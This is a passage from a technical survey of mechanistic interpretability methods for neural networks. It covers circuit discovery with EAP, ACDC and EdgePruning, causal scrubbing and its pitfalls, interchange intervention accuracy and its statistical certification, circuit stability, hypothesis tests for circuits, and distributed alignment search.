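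EAP fails where a gate's function is flat. With both heads on, $x$ is 2. The OR function is flat there, so each head gets a score of 0, while the AND function has a slope of 1. With both heads off, $x$ is 0, where OR has a slope of 1 and AND is flat. The check confirms the reasoning about gates, but it doesn't measure how common such gates are in trained networks.

### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

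A circuit can reproduce the network's output and still omit one of the two inputs to an OR gate. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch such omissions. A circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is complete if it and the full network $\mathcal{G}$ give similar outputs after we remove any set $\mathcal{K}$ of the circuit's components from both. If either $A_1$ or $A_2$ can switch on a receiver but the circuit contains only $A_1$, removing $A_1$ switches the receiver off in the circuit, while $A_2$ keeps it on in the full network.

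This definition requires a test for every subset of the circuit, so Chen and colleagues use a measure from other work that needs fewer tests. They remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much the output changes. This removal test can miss connections in an AND gate, because removing one of them already disables the gate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND and additive connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best score on the removal test needs every OR and additive connection but only one from each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass one of these checks and still miss an interaction that the other would expose.

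Their remedy is to search in both directions at once. With $x$ the clean input, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one and $D$ the distance between two output distributions, they look for a circuit of limited size that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\mathcal{G}(x),\, \mathcal{C}(x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(\mathcal{G}(\tilde{x}),\, \mathcal{C}(\tilde{x}, x)\big)\big]$$

In $\mathcal{C}(x, \tilde{x})$, the circuit carries clean activations and the rest of the network carries corrupted ones. $\mathcal{C}(\tilde{x}, x)$ reverses this. The second term penalises omitting an OR connection, because a clean activation on that connection is enough to switch the receiver on in a run that should behave as if the input were corrupted.

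### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI, Greater-Than and syntactic agreement tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, as one would expect if noising misses OR connections. The gap was largest for EAP. Circuits from the two searches were about equally faithful, except with EAP, where noising alone did much worse. Denoising alone gave the least faithful circuits.

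Chen and colleagues also ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which two of the resulting circuits differed. On the IOI task with 5,000 connections, the combined search reduced this count by 127 for ACDC, 509.5 for EdgePruning and 14.5 for EAP. The small reduction for EAP fits the account, since a method that finds no OR connections makes no arbitrary choice between them. The large reduction for EdgePruning is harder to interpret because the combined version averaged two separately trained masks, which would probably reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

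They ran noising and denoising separately to identify the type of gate. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing one had a similar effect to removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for additive gates, removing two had a far larger effect than removing one.

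In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, such as S-inhibition and induction heads feeding a name mover. Heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding an S-inhibition head, were mostly combined by OR gates. This suggests where a high-level model needs an AND and where one variable can represent several components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits are not clearly more faithful than existing ones.

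### What misclassifies gates

The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. Chen and colleagues fixed the noising circuit for the IOI task at 100 connections and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was much smaller, many additive connections appeared only in the noising circuit and got the label AND. When it was much larger, many got the label OR. They therefore assume that circuits of equal size align best.

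Keeping the two circuits the same size also forces the numbers of AND and OR connections to be equal. If each search keeps 100 connections and 60 are in both circuits, 40 connections get the label AND and 40 get the label OR, whatever the network does. The proportions also depend on the search method. ACDC gives nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while EdgePruning gives far more additive ones. These proportions therefore should not be read as a count of the gates in GPT-2 small.

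A cutoff can also hide a strong interaction. Suppose we apply the same rule to the attention heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, and keep the top 26 in each direction. The name mover L9H9 would be in both lists and count as additive, although its denoising effect is almost nine times its noising effect.

Exclusive or is another difficult case. If the clean input sets both senders to 1 and the corrupted input sets both to 0, the output is 0 on either input. Changing one sender switches the output to 1 from either starting input, so the rule labels the gate additive. But the effect of each sender depends entirely on the other. Removing both senders would expose the error, because the output would return to 0.

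### Path patching

When we replace a component's activation, every later component that reads it receives the new value. Path patching restricts the change to chosen receivers. Geiger and colleagues describe the version that Wang and colleagues used as two nested interventions:

1. Run the network on the base input, with the sender fixed at its source value and a chosen set of other components frozen at their base values. Record the value that each receiver takes.
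2. Run the network on the base input again, with the receivers fixed at the recorded values and the sender left alone.

The earlier example of self-repair, in which P adds 10 to the output and N reads P and subtracts 7, shows the benefit of intervening on one connection at a time. If we set P to 0 only on its connection to N, N stops subtracting while P still contributes 10, so the output rises from 3 to 10. If we set P to 0 only on its direct connection to the output, N still subtracts 7, so the output falls to −7. The two changes, +7 and −10, add up to the change of −3 from setting P to 0 everywhere.

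Path patching therefore reveals that N depends on P, while ordinary replacement of P measures only P's total effect. But connections, like components, can form gates. If two connections feed an OR gate, noising either one alone has no effect, so we have to noise both together or use denoising instead.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts from the idea that an explanation determines which activations we can exchange without changing the network's behaviour. If a component matters only because it holds a certain sum, its activation on any other input with the same sum should do equally well. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The procedure is recursive:

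1. Choose a base input and begin at the network's output.
2. For each connection that is irrelevant according to the explanation, draw a random input and take the sender's activation from it.
3. For the relevant connections, draw an input on which the matching high-level variable has the same value as before, and take the activations from that input.
4. Treat each of these activations in the same way, working back to the network's inputs, so that every activation is itself assembled from several inputs.
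5. Compute the output, repeat for many base inputs, and compare the performance with that of the intact network.

In the earlier adding network, the base input (1, 3, 5) gives an $S_1$ of 4 and a $w$ of 5. We can take the activation for $S_1$ from (2, 2, 8), whose first two numbers also sum to 4, and the activation for $w$ from (7, 1, 5), whose third number is also 5. All other activations come from unrelated inputs. The output should still be 9.

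A preserved score is evidence that the details the explanation omits don't matter to average performance. Because scrubbing replaces all the discarded activations at once, it can detect interactions that single replacements miss. In the network with the extra term, the discarded bypass takes random values while the two neurons keep their values. With uniform inputs, both brackets are nonzero in a quarter of the runs, and the output is wrong in all of those runs.

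Scrubbing can also give one component different values for different receivers. Suppose B feeds both C and D, and C feeds D. An ordinary interchange gives C and D the same value of B. Scrubbing can give D the value B takes on one input while computing C from the value B takes on another. This makes the test stricter, but the number of activations to assemble can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues' recursive interchange interventions can produce the same states, but a standard interchange test doesn't include these interventions.

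Scrubbing's weakness is that it never changes the value of a high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues point out that it uses the high-level model only to choose inputs, without intervening on it. In the adding network, an interchange test can set $S_1$ to 9 and check that the output becomes 14, whereas scrubbing checks only that the output remains 9.

An explanation can pass causal scrubbing by discarding no information. If every high-level variable stores the entire input, the only input that matches the base input on any variable is the base input itself. Scrubbing then changes nothing, and the explanation gets a perfect score without explaining anything. In an interchange test, the same explanation would have to predict the output when different variables hold different inputs.

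### When errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tests the method on synthetic graphs with known correct explanations. Scrubbing identified the true explanations and could measure how wrong a false one was, but it also accepted some false ones when it improved the model's performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average loss unchanged.

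Suppose a network should output the bit $x_1$ but outputs $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. With uniform inputs, it is right half the time, exactly when $x_2$ is 0. The proposed explanation leaves out $x_2$ and so misses the interaction. Scrubbing therefore replaces $x_2$ with a random bit, and the scrubbed network is also right half the time.

| Original value of $x_2$ | Accuracy before scrubbing | Accuracy after scrubbing |
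|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Both, equally often | 50% | 50% |

The explanation recovers all of the network's performance even though $x_2$ determines on every input whether the network is right. An interchange test on $x_1$ would give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 50%, no better than chance for a binary output. This kind of cancellation can only happen in a network that makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve on perfect performance.

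Averaging outputs instead of losses can hide the errors that scrubbing causes, even when the network is perfect. In the network with the extra term, scrubbing makes the output too high by $c$ in one eighth of runs and too low by $c$ in another eighth, so the mean output is exactly right.

In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter suggested using the original model's outputs as the correct labels. In the XOR example, this would lower the score from 100% to 50% and expose the false explanation. Another commenter defended using a single average because the average is sometimes what we want to explain, such as why a model does well on a validation set. That is reasonable for that purpose, but an explanation that accounts for average performance may still predict individual interventions wrongly. Using it as a causal abstraction therefore requires comparing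 outputs input by input.

### The cost of testing every combination

Testing all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentence pairs takes about 10 million patched runs, which is feasible for a model of that size. Testing every set of heads is impossible, because the 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets (about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$), and a computer that tested a million subsets per second would need about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years. Giving each variable its own source input also increases the number of cases. With $N$ inputs and $k$ variables, there are $N^{k+1}$ combinations of a base input and $k$ sources, or a trillion for 1,000 inputs and three variables.

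Grouping components by function reduces the number of combinations to test. If we treat the seven groups of the IOI circuit as single units and put all the remaining heads in an eighth group, there are only 28 pairs and 256 subsets, so we can test every subset on many inputs. If two groups interact, we can split them to find the heads responsible.

This approach assumes that the members of a group do the same thing and that their interactions with other groups don't cancel. For example, the S-inhibition head L8H6 has a large negative cross-interaction with the induction head L5H5 and a large positive one with the negative name mover L10H7. If L5H5 and L10H7 were in one group, their interactions with L8H6 would add up to only +0.127, plus any three-way interaction. A weak interaction between groups therefore doesn't rule out strong interactions between their members.

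Interactions inside a group also go untested, because all the members change together. This is a risk with the eight backup name movers, which respond differently when the name movers are replaced. The effects of some barely change, while the effect of another reverses. The functional labels often come from earlier patching experiments, so any connection those experiments missed can end up in the wrong group.

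### What comparing outputs leaves untested

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, make a more basic objection to interchange tests. IIA uses only the high-level model's output after an intervention and does not test the model's variables, its rules or the graph that connects them. Two high-level models that give the same output under every tested intervention therefore have the same IIA.

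Muratore and Mathis use the example of a multiple-choice question with four options, where the high-level variable is the position of the correct option. A standard analysis specifies an algorithm that finds the option matching the question, records its position and outputs its label. Muratore and Mathis instead specify only the possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow an intervention. They take the expected answers from the network itself and learn a small set of directions in activation space such that intervening on them produces those answers.

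They compared this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which also learns such directions but needs an algorithm to supply the expected answers. The figures below are the best IIA over all layers for the position variable, on a multiple-choice task in open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | DAS, with an algorithm | Answers and a rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93% | 92% |
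| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 100% | 100% |

The second method used more data and training in this comparison, but Muratore and Mathis also found the two methods on par when data and training were matched. On another task, about attributes of entities, DAS did better. The multiple-choice results still support the objection, because a method that never used the algorithm reached the same score. A high IIA for the position variable is therefore no evidence that the network finds the matching option rather than, say, eliminating the three wrong ones. Both algorithms arrive at the same position and predict the same output when we change it.

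IIA tests any part of the high-level model that affects the output under the chosen interventions. If a rule gives the wrong value after an intervention and that value changes the high-level model's output, the comparison can fail. IIA doesn't detect errors that never reach the output, and it doesn't test rules that are never used under those interventions.

Checking intermediate variables as well as the output would expose a false dependence between those variables. Suppose a network copies a bit $x$ into $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $h_1$. A high-level model has $V_1 = x$, $V_2 = V_1$ and output $V_1$, with $V_1$ matched to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$. The outputs of the model and the network always match, even under joint interventions. But if we set $h_1$ to 1 on an input of 0, the model predicts that $V_2$ becomes 1, while $h_2$ stays 0 because it does not depend on $h_1$. Geiger and colleagues'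 general definition of approximate abstraction allows this check, since its similarity measure can cover all the variables and not only the output.

Checking intermediate values can also show where a failed prediction goes wrong. In the self-repair example, we can tell from the output only that an explanation without N's dependence on P is wrong when we set P to 0. If we also read N, we see that it contributes 0 instead of the predicted −7. Reading components separately would also reveal changes that cancel in the output, such as equal and opposite changes in two later components.

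To check activations against the high-level model, we have to translate them into high-level values. The usual alignment defines this translation only for activations that some input produces, but an intervention can give later components activations that no input does. We then need another way to translate those activations, such as a trained classifier, and a mismatch may come from an error in the classifier rather than in the high-level model.

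Single-variable tests wouldn't reveal the extra term $c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2)$, even with a perfect translation, because replacing $h_1$ alone leaves both $h_2$ and the output at the values the high-level model predicts. If the position is the only intermediate variable, intermediate checks also wouldn't distinguish finding the right option from eliminating the wrong ones. To tell these apart, we would have to add variables for the individual options, match them to components and intervene on several of them together.

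## How many interventions are enough, and drawn from which distribution?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matched interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Like circuit faithfulness, it is an average over the inputs and interventions that the experimenter chose, so an IIA of 95% can't be interpreted without knowing which inputs and interventions were used. The number of interventions needed depends on how precise the average has to be, but no number is enough if the chosen distribution leaves out the interventions that matter.

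### Sampling error and the wrong target

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes both kinds of score as one quantity:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is the score of a single test, between 0 and 1. For IIA, $Y$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For activation patching, $Y$ can be the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes, clipped to $[0, 1]$.

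Suppose we care about the average $\theta^*$ under some other distribution, and our estimate from $n$ tests is $\hat\theta_n$. Then

$$\hat\theta_n - \theta^* = (\hat\theta_n - \theta) + (\theta - \theta^*)$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the error from choosing the wrong distribution, which does not depend on $n$. In the constructed network with the extra term $c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2)$, a million single-variable tests would give an IIA of 100% with a tiny margin of error, but the IIA for joint tests is 75%.

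### From a fixed sample to a watched one

If we fix the number of independent tests in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains $\theta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \text{so a half-width of } \varepsilon \text{ needs } n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a half-width of 0.02 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4,612 tests ($\lceil \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.02^2) \rceil$). A half-width of 0.01 takes four times as many. The inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it overestimates the number of tests needed when nearly all of them agree. If all 4,612 tests succeeded, an exact binomial calculation would put the failure rate below 0.07% with 95% confidence.

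Pairing 1,000 inputs in every possible way gives a million tests, but they aren't independent because they reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so entering a million into the formula would greatly overstate the precision.

The interval also fails if the experimenter watches the results and stops when they look good, because every check is another chance to be wrong. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the whole sequence of intervals is valid however often the experimenter checks. A half-width of 0.02 then requires about 31,000 tests instead of 4,612.

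A second method usually needs far fewer. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every test at odds that are fair if $m$ is correct:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the 95% interval consists of the values of $m$ for which the capital is still below 20. When the scores vary little, the capital for wrong values of $m$ grows quickly and the interval soon becomes narrow.

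An experimenter who has seen some failures may want to search for similar ones. A plain average would then be too pessimistic, so Asiaee weights each test by its probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the actual sampling rule. An intervention that the experimenter samples four times as often as $\Pi$ would counts a quarter as much. Drawing a fixed share of tests from $\Pi$ keeps the weights from becoming very large.

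In Asiaee's tests, a sampler that learned from failures gave a modest gain at best. Showing that a poor abstraction scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with this sampler. Showing that a good one scored above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with this sampler. Each median comes from only five runs. Reweighting keeps the target the same, but it can't recover interventions to which the sampling rule gives zero probability.

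### Certified scores on MNIST and the IOI task

Asiaee tested the intervals on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept some of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer, and they were not algorithms a person could read. Each test took two images and swapped each retained neuron's value independently with probability $p$. The table gives the share of matching predictions when 256 neurons remained.

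| Compression method | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the neurons that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge neurons through fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Drop neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At $p = 0.1$, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the first model scores at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,141. At $p = 0.5$, no compressed model scored close to 0.90.

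Some of the differences between methods have no statistical support. With 128 neurons and $p = 0.5$, dropping the least variable neurons scored 0.493 and merging scored 0.483, but the confidence interval around each score has a half-width of 0.046. With 256 neurons, a direct comparison on the same tests found that the rate of disagreement with the network was 0.033 lower for merging than for random dropping. The half-width for this difference was 0.067 by Hoeffding and 0.016 by betting, so only the betting interval excludes zero. A researcher who had planned to use Hoeffding would have had to report no detectable difference.

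The other experiment restored groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Five circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 tests, the confidence intervals had half-widths of about 0.070 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with the betting method. The betting intervals for the 3-head circuit (0.964) and the 13-head circuit (0.972) still overlap slightly, so they don't establish that the ten extra heads help.

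They also do not establish that three heads are enough to explain the behaviour. These three are name movers, and their stored clean outputs already contain the right name, so measuring recovery, however precisely, does not test their dependence on earlier heads.

### Swap probability and pairs of variables

If an experimenter swaps each variable independently with probability $p$, a fraction $p^2$ of the tests swap both variables in a given pair. In the network with the extra term, the high-level model fails a quarter of the tests that swap both variables and none of the others, so its overall failure rate is $p^2/4$.

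| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that swap a given pair together | 1% | 25% |
| Tests that swap a given three together | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| IIA in the network with the extra term | 99.75% | 93.75% |
| Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure | 1,197 | 47 |

At $p = 0.1$, the 4,612 tests from the earlier calculation would produce about 12 failures, too few to distinguish the score from a perfect one with a margin of 0.02. A high score at low $p$ is therefore weak evidence against an interaction between any particular pair. It is better evidence against widespread interaction, because swapping each of 256 coordinates with probability 0.1 changes about 26 of them, and so hundreds of pairs, in each test.

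The fall from 0.990 to 0.689 on MNIST probably occurs because mixing two images brings the leading digits' scores close together, so that a small error from the missing neurons changes the answer. It does not measure interaction, since the second hidden layer feeds directly into the ten output scores, where its neurons' contributions add up. The way disagreement is counted also matters more at high $p$. In another of Asiaee's comparisons, three measures gave similar results up to $p = 0.2$, but at $p = 0.5$ the share of matching answers was 0.674, while a measure based on the whole output distribution gave 0.578.

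A single value of $p$ mixes tests of different sizes, so separate scores for single and joint swaps are more informative.

### The replacement method is part of the question

For circuits, the choice of distribution includes what the experimenter replaces the discarded components with. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to recover 87% of the logit difference in GPT-2 small. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well over 100% when they used the token positions specified by the circuit. Taking replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every token position. The score rose with the number of prompts averaged and was higher when the repeated name came first in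 the sentence.

The choice of replacement activations can change what a circuit's score means. In one task, Pythia-2.8B chooses which of three sports an athlete plays. If we replace all its activations with averages, information about the athlete is missing, and the model is right about a third of the time, as if guessing. If we take the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, they carry misleading information that points to a wrong answer, and the model is right 0% of the time.

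In a compiled Tracr program, the replacement method determines which circuit is correct. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines an optimal circuit only if the replacement method and the metric are also specified.

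The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages gives 287.5%. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider such extremes largely benign because they tend to occur where the full model's effect is small. That is a good reason not to average percentages, but it is less reassuring about the middle half of the IOI prompts, whose scores also spread over a range of up to 50%.

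### What changes when the data change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much a discovered circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each input and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with the gradient-based method EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

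An average can be reliable despite variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But circuit discovery then applies a cutoff, and a small error can move a connection across it.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time, using EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models of at most about a billion parameters. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

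Changing the analysis settings can affect the resulting circuit more than changing the data. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits had only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs respectively, so circuit faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either. The instability on the other two tasks is less surprising, because most of those circuits were poor explanations that gave different answers from the model on about 70% of inputs or more.

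The strength of the corruption also changes the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate noise level. Changing the noise level changes what the experiment measures, much as a head's measured interaction depends on how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are.

Better estimators and more data can reduce the sampling part of the problem. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and found that circuits from their method, CEAP, overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation between two inputs by the average gradient along the path between them. CEAP divides the path into steps and multiplies the change in each step by the gradient there. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers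 became steadily more stable as the number of images grew.

Neither remedy helps if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different sentence templates on a subject-verb agreement task. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. Adding more prompts from both groups gives a more precise average over two mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were fairly stable under paraphrasing, with an index of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the two results do not directly conflict. An abstraction tested on several templates should have a separate score for each.

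Two other methods report how stable each part of a circuit is. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if it is still selected after small edits to the dataset. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often a connection stays in the circuit across a family of analysis settings. Both show which parts are fragile, but only relative to the chosen dataset or family of settings.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

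*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that measuring sampling variation is not enough and that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already built such tests for circuits. Three of them express strict ideals:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
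- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path, which serves as an example of a useless one.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. All the models were small, the largest being GPT-2 small.

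| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Reported both ways |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data do not refute the ideal. Passing is easier with a small sample, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a violation. The induction circuit passed the independence test on 40 text sequences. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the full model but ignores by how much, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass, while one that is always slightly worse would fail.

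Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model, and the other two circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. This is good evidence that the search found something real, even though removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, would reduce faithfulness only slightly.

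The comparison of damage was less clear because it depended on the replacement values. When Shi and colleagues took these values from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured the same effect for the IOI circuit. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros as replacement values.

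## How free may the mapping between network and causal model be?

A flexible enough mapping can make almost any high-level model pass every interchange test on almost any network, so the mapping must be restricted. Matching variables with single neurons is too strict for many networks, so researchers usually allow directions in activation space. This assumes that networks store information along such directions, and a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not prove that assumption.

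### Why directions instead of neurons

A neuron can help represent several quantities, and a single quantity can be spread over many neurons. If a causal model fails when we map its variables to individual neurons, we may only have chosen the wrong coordinates, as with the earlier AND network with the 20° rotation.

Searching for the right neurons was also slow because researchers had to try candidate groups one by one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead learns a rotation by gradient descent.

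### DAS step by step

The experimenter first picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each high-level variable gets. Training then repeats these steps for many combinations of base and source inputs:

1. Run the network on the base input and on each source input, and record the hidden state at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each hidden state by a rotation matrix $R$, which gives its coordinates along new axes.
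3. Replace the base's coordinates for a variable with those from its source, and leave the rest alone.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1}$ to return to the original neurons, and let the later layers run.
5. Compare the output with the one the high-level model gives after the matching intervention, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference.

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout, so only the rotation changes. Let $h(b)$ be the hidden state on the base input and $h(s_j)$ the state on the $j$-th source. $P_j$ keeps the coordinates of the $j$-th variable and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the same for the coordinates that belong to no variable under intervention. The new hidden state is

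$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big)$$

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of that AND network, which returns True if its two hidden neurons sum to more than 1.8. The neurons have values (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (1, 1). Setting the first variable to its source value makes the high-level model return True. Setting the first neuron to its source value gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network returns False. With the right rotation, the base and source states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Setting the first rotated coordinate to its source value then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). These values sum to 1.88, so the network returns True.

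The first test on a trained network used the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation of the first hidden layer that gave an IIA of 100% for the model with one variable per pair. The best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60%, and the group of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

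A second rotation, applied to the coordinates found for "the first pair matches", could not extract the identity of the first object (51%, about chance), so those coordinates seem to hold the relation itself.

Geiger and colleagues got a different result with BERT, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 100% for the variable "one word entails the other", but a second rotation split those coordinates almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The network had stored both words there but had not yet computed the relation, which depends on both together. IIA was still 100% because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. Even a linear map can therefore place an interaction at the wrong point in the computation.

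### Finding the right layer

DAS has to train separate rotations for every layer that might hold a variable. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search by comparing effects. It swaps the values of each high-level variable and each candidate part of the network across many pairs of inputs, and records how the output changes. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, then pairs variables with the parts that have similar effects. The search can start with whole layers and continue inside the most promising one. The method uses a separate set of inputs to choose how many parts to use and how strongly to change them.

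Chang and colleagues tested this on a task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions about colours. The high-level model has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter. The table gives the average IIA over five runs. Masking methods learn which coordinates to swap without learning new axes. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoder features come from a second network trained to break activations into many parts, each of which is rarely active.

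| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS on every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| DAS on the layers PLOT selects | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT in two stages, principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Masking, principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |
| Masking, sparse autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
| Masking, original coordinates | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |

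DAS has the best average, but only because of its score on the position variable. For the letter variable, principal components do better than the rotations DAS learns, although they are computed without using the high-level model. Sparse autoencoder features do better than the original coordinates for the letter and worse for the position. The best coordinates therefore depend on the variable, even within one task and one 2-billion-parameter model.

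PLOT also weakens the early evidence against neurons, because the poor results for them in 2023 may have been partly due to the search method. On the task with two pairs of objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3% with individual neurons, compared with 99.7% for DAS, and took 4 seconds instead of 184. The comparison is inexact because Chang and colleagues trained their own networks, and because PLOT can combine neurons from several layers and push an activation past its source value, which an ordinary interchange intervention cannot do.

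### The theorem that any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the definition rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an exact abstraction of any network, under single and joint interchange interventions alike, if five conditions hold:

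- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state in that layer leads to that answer.
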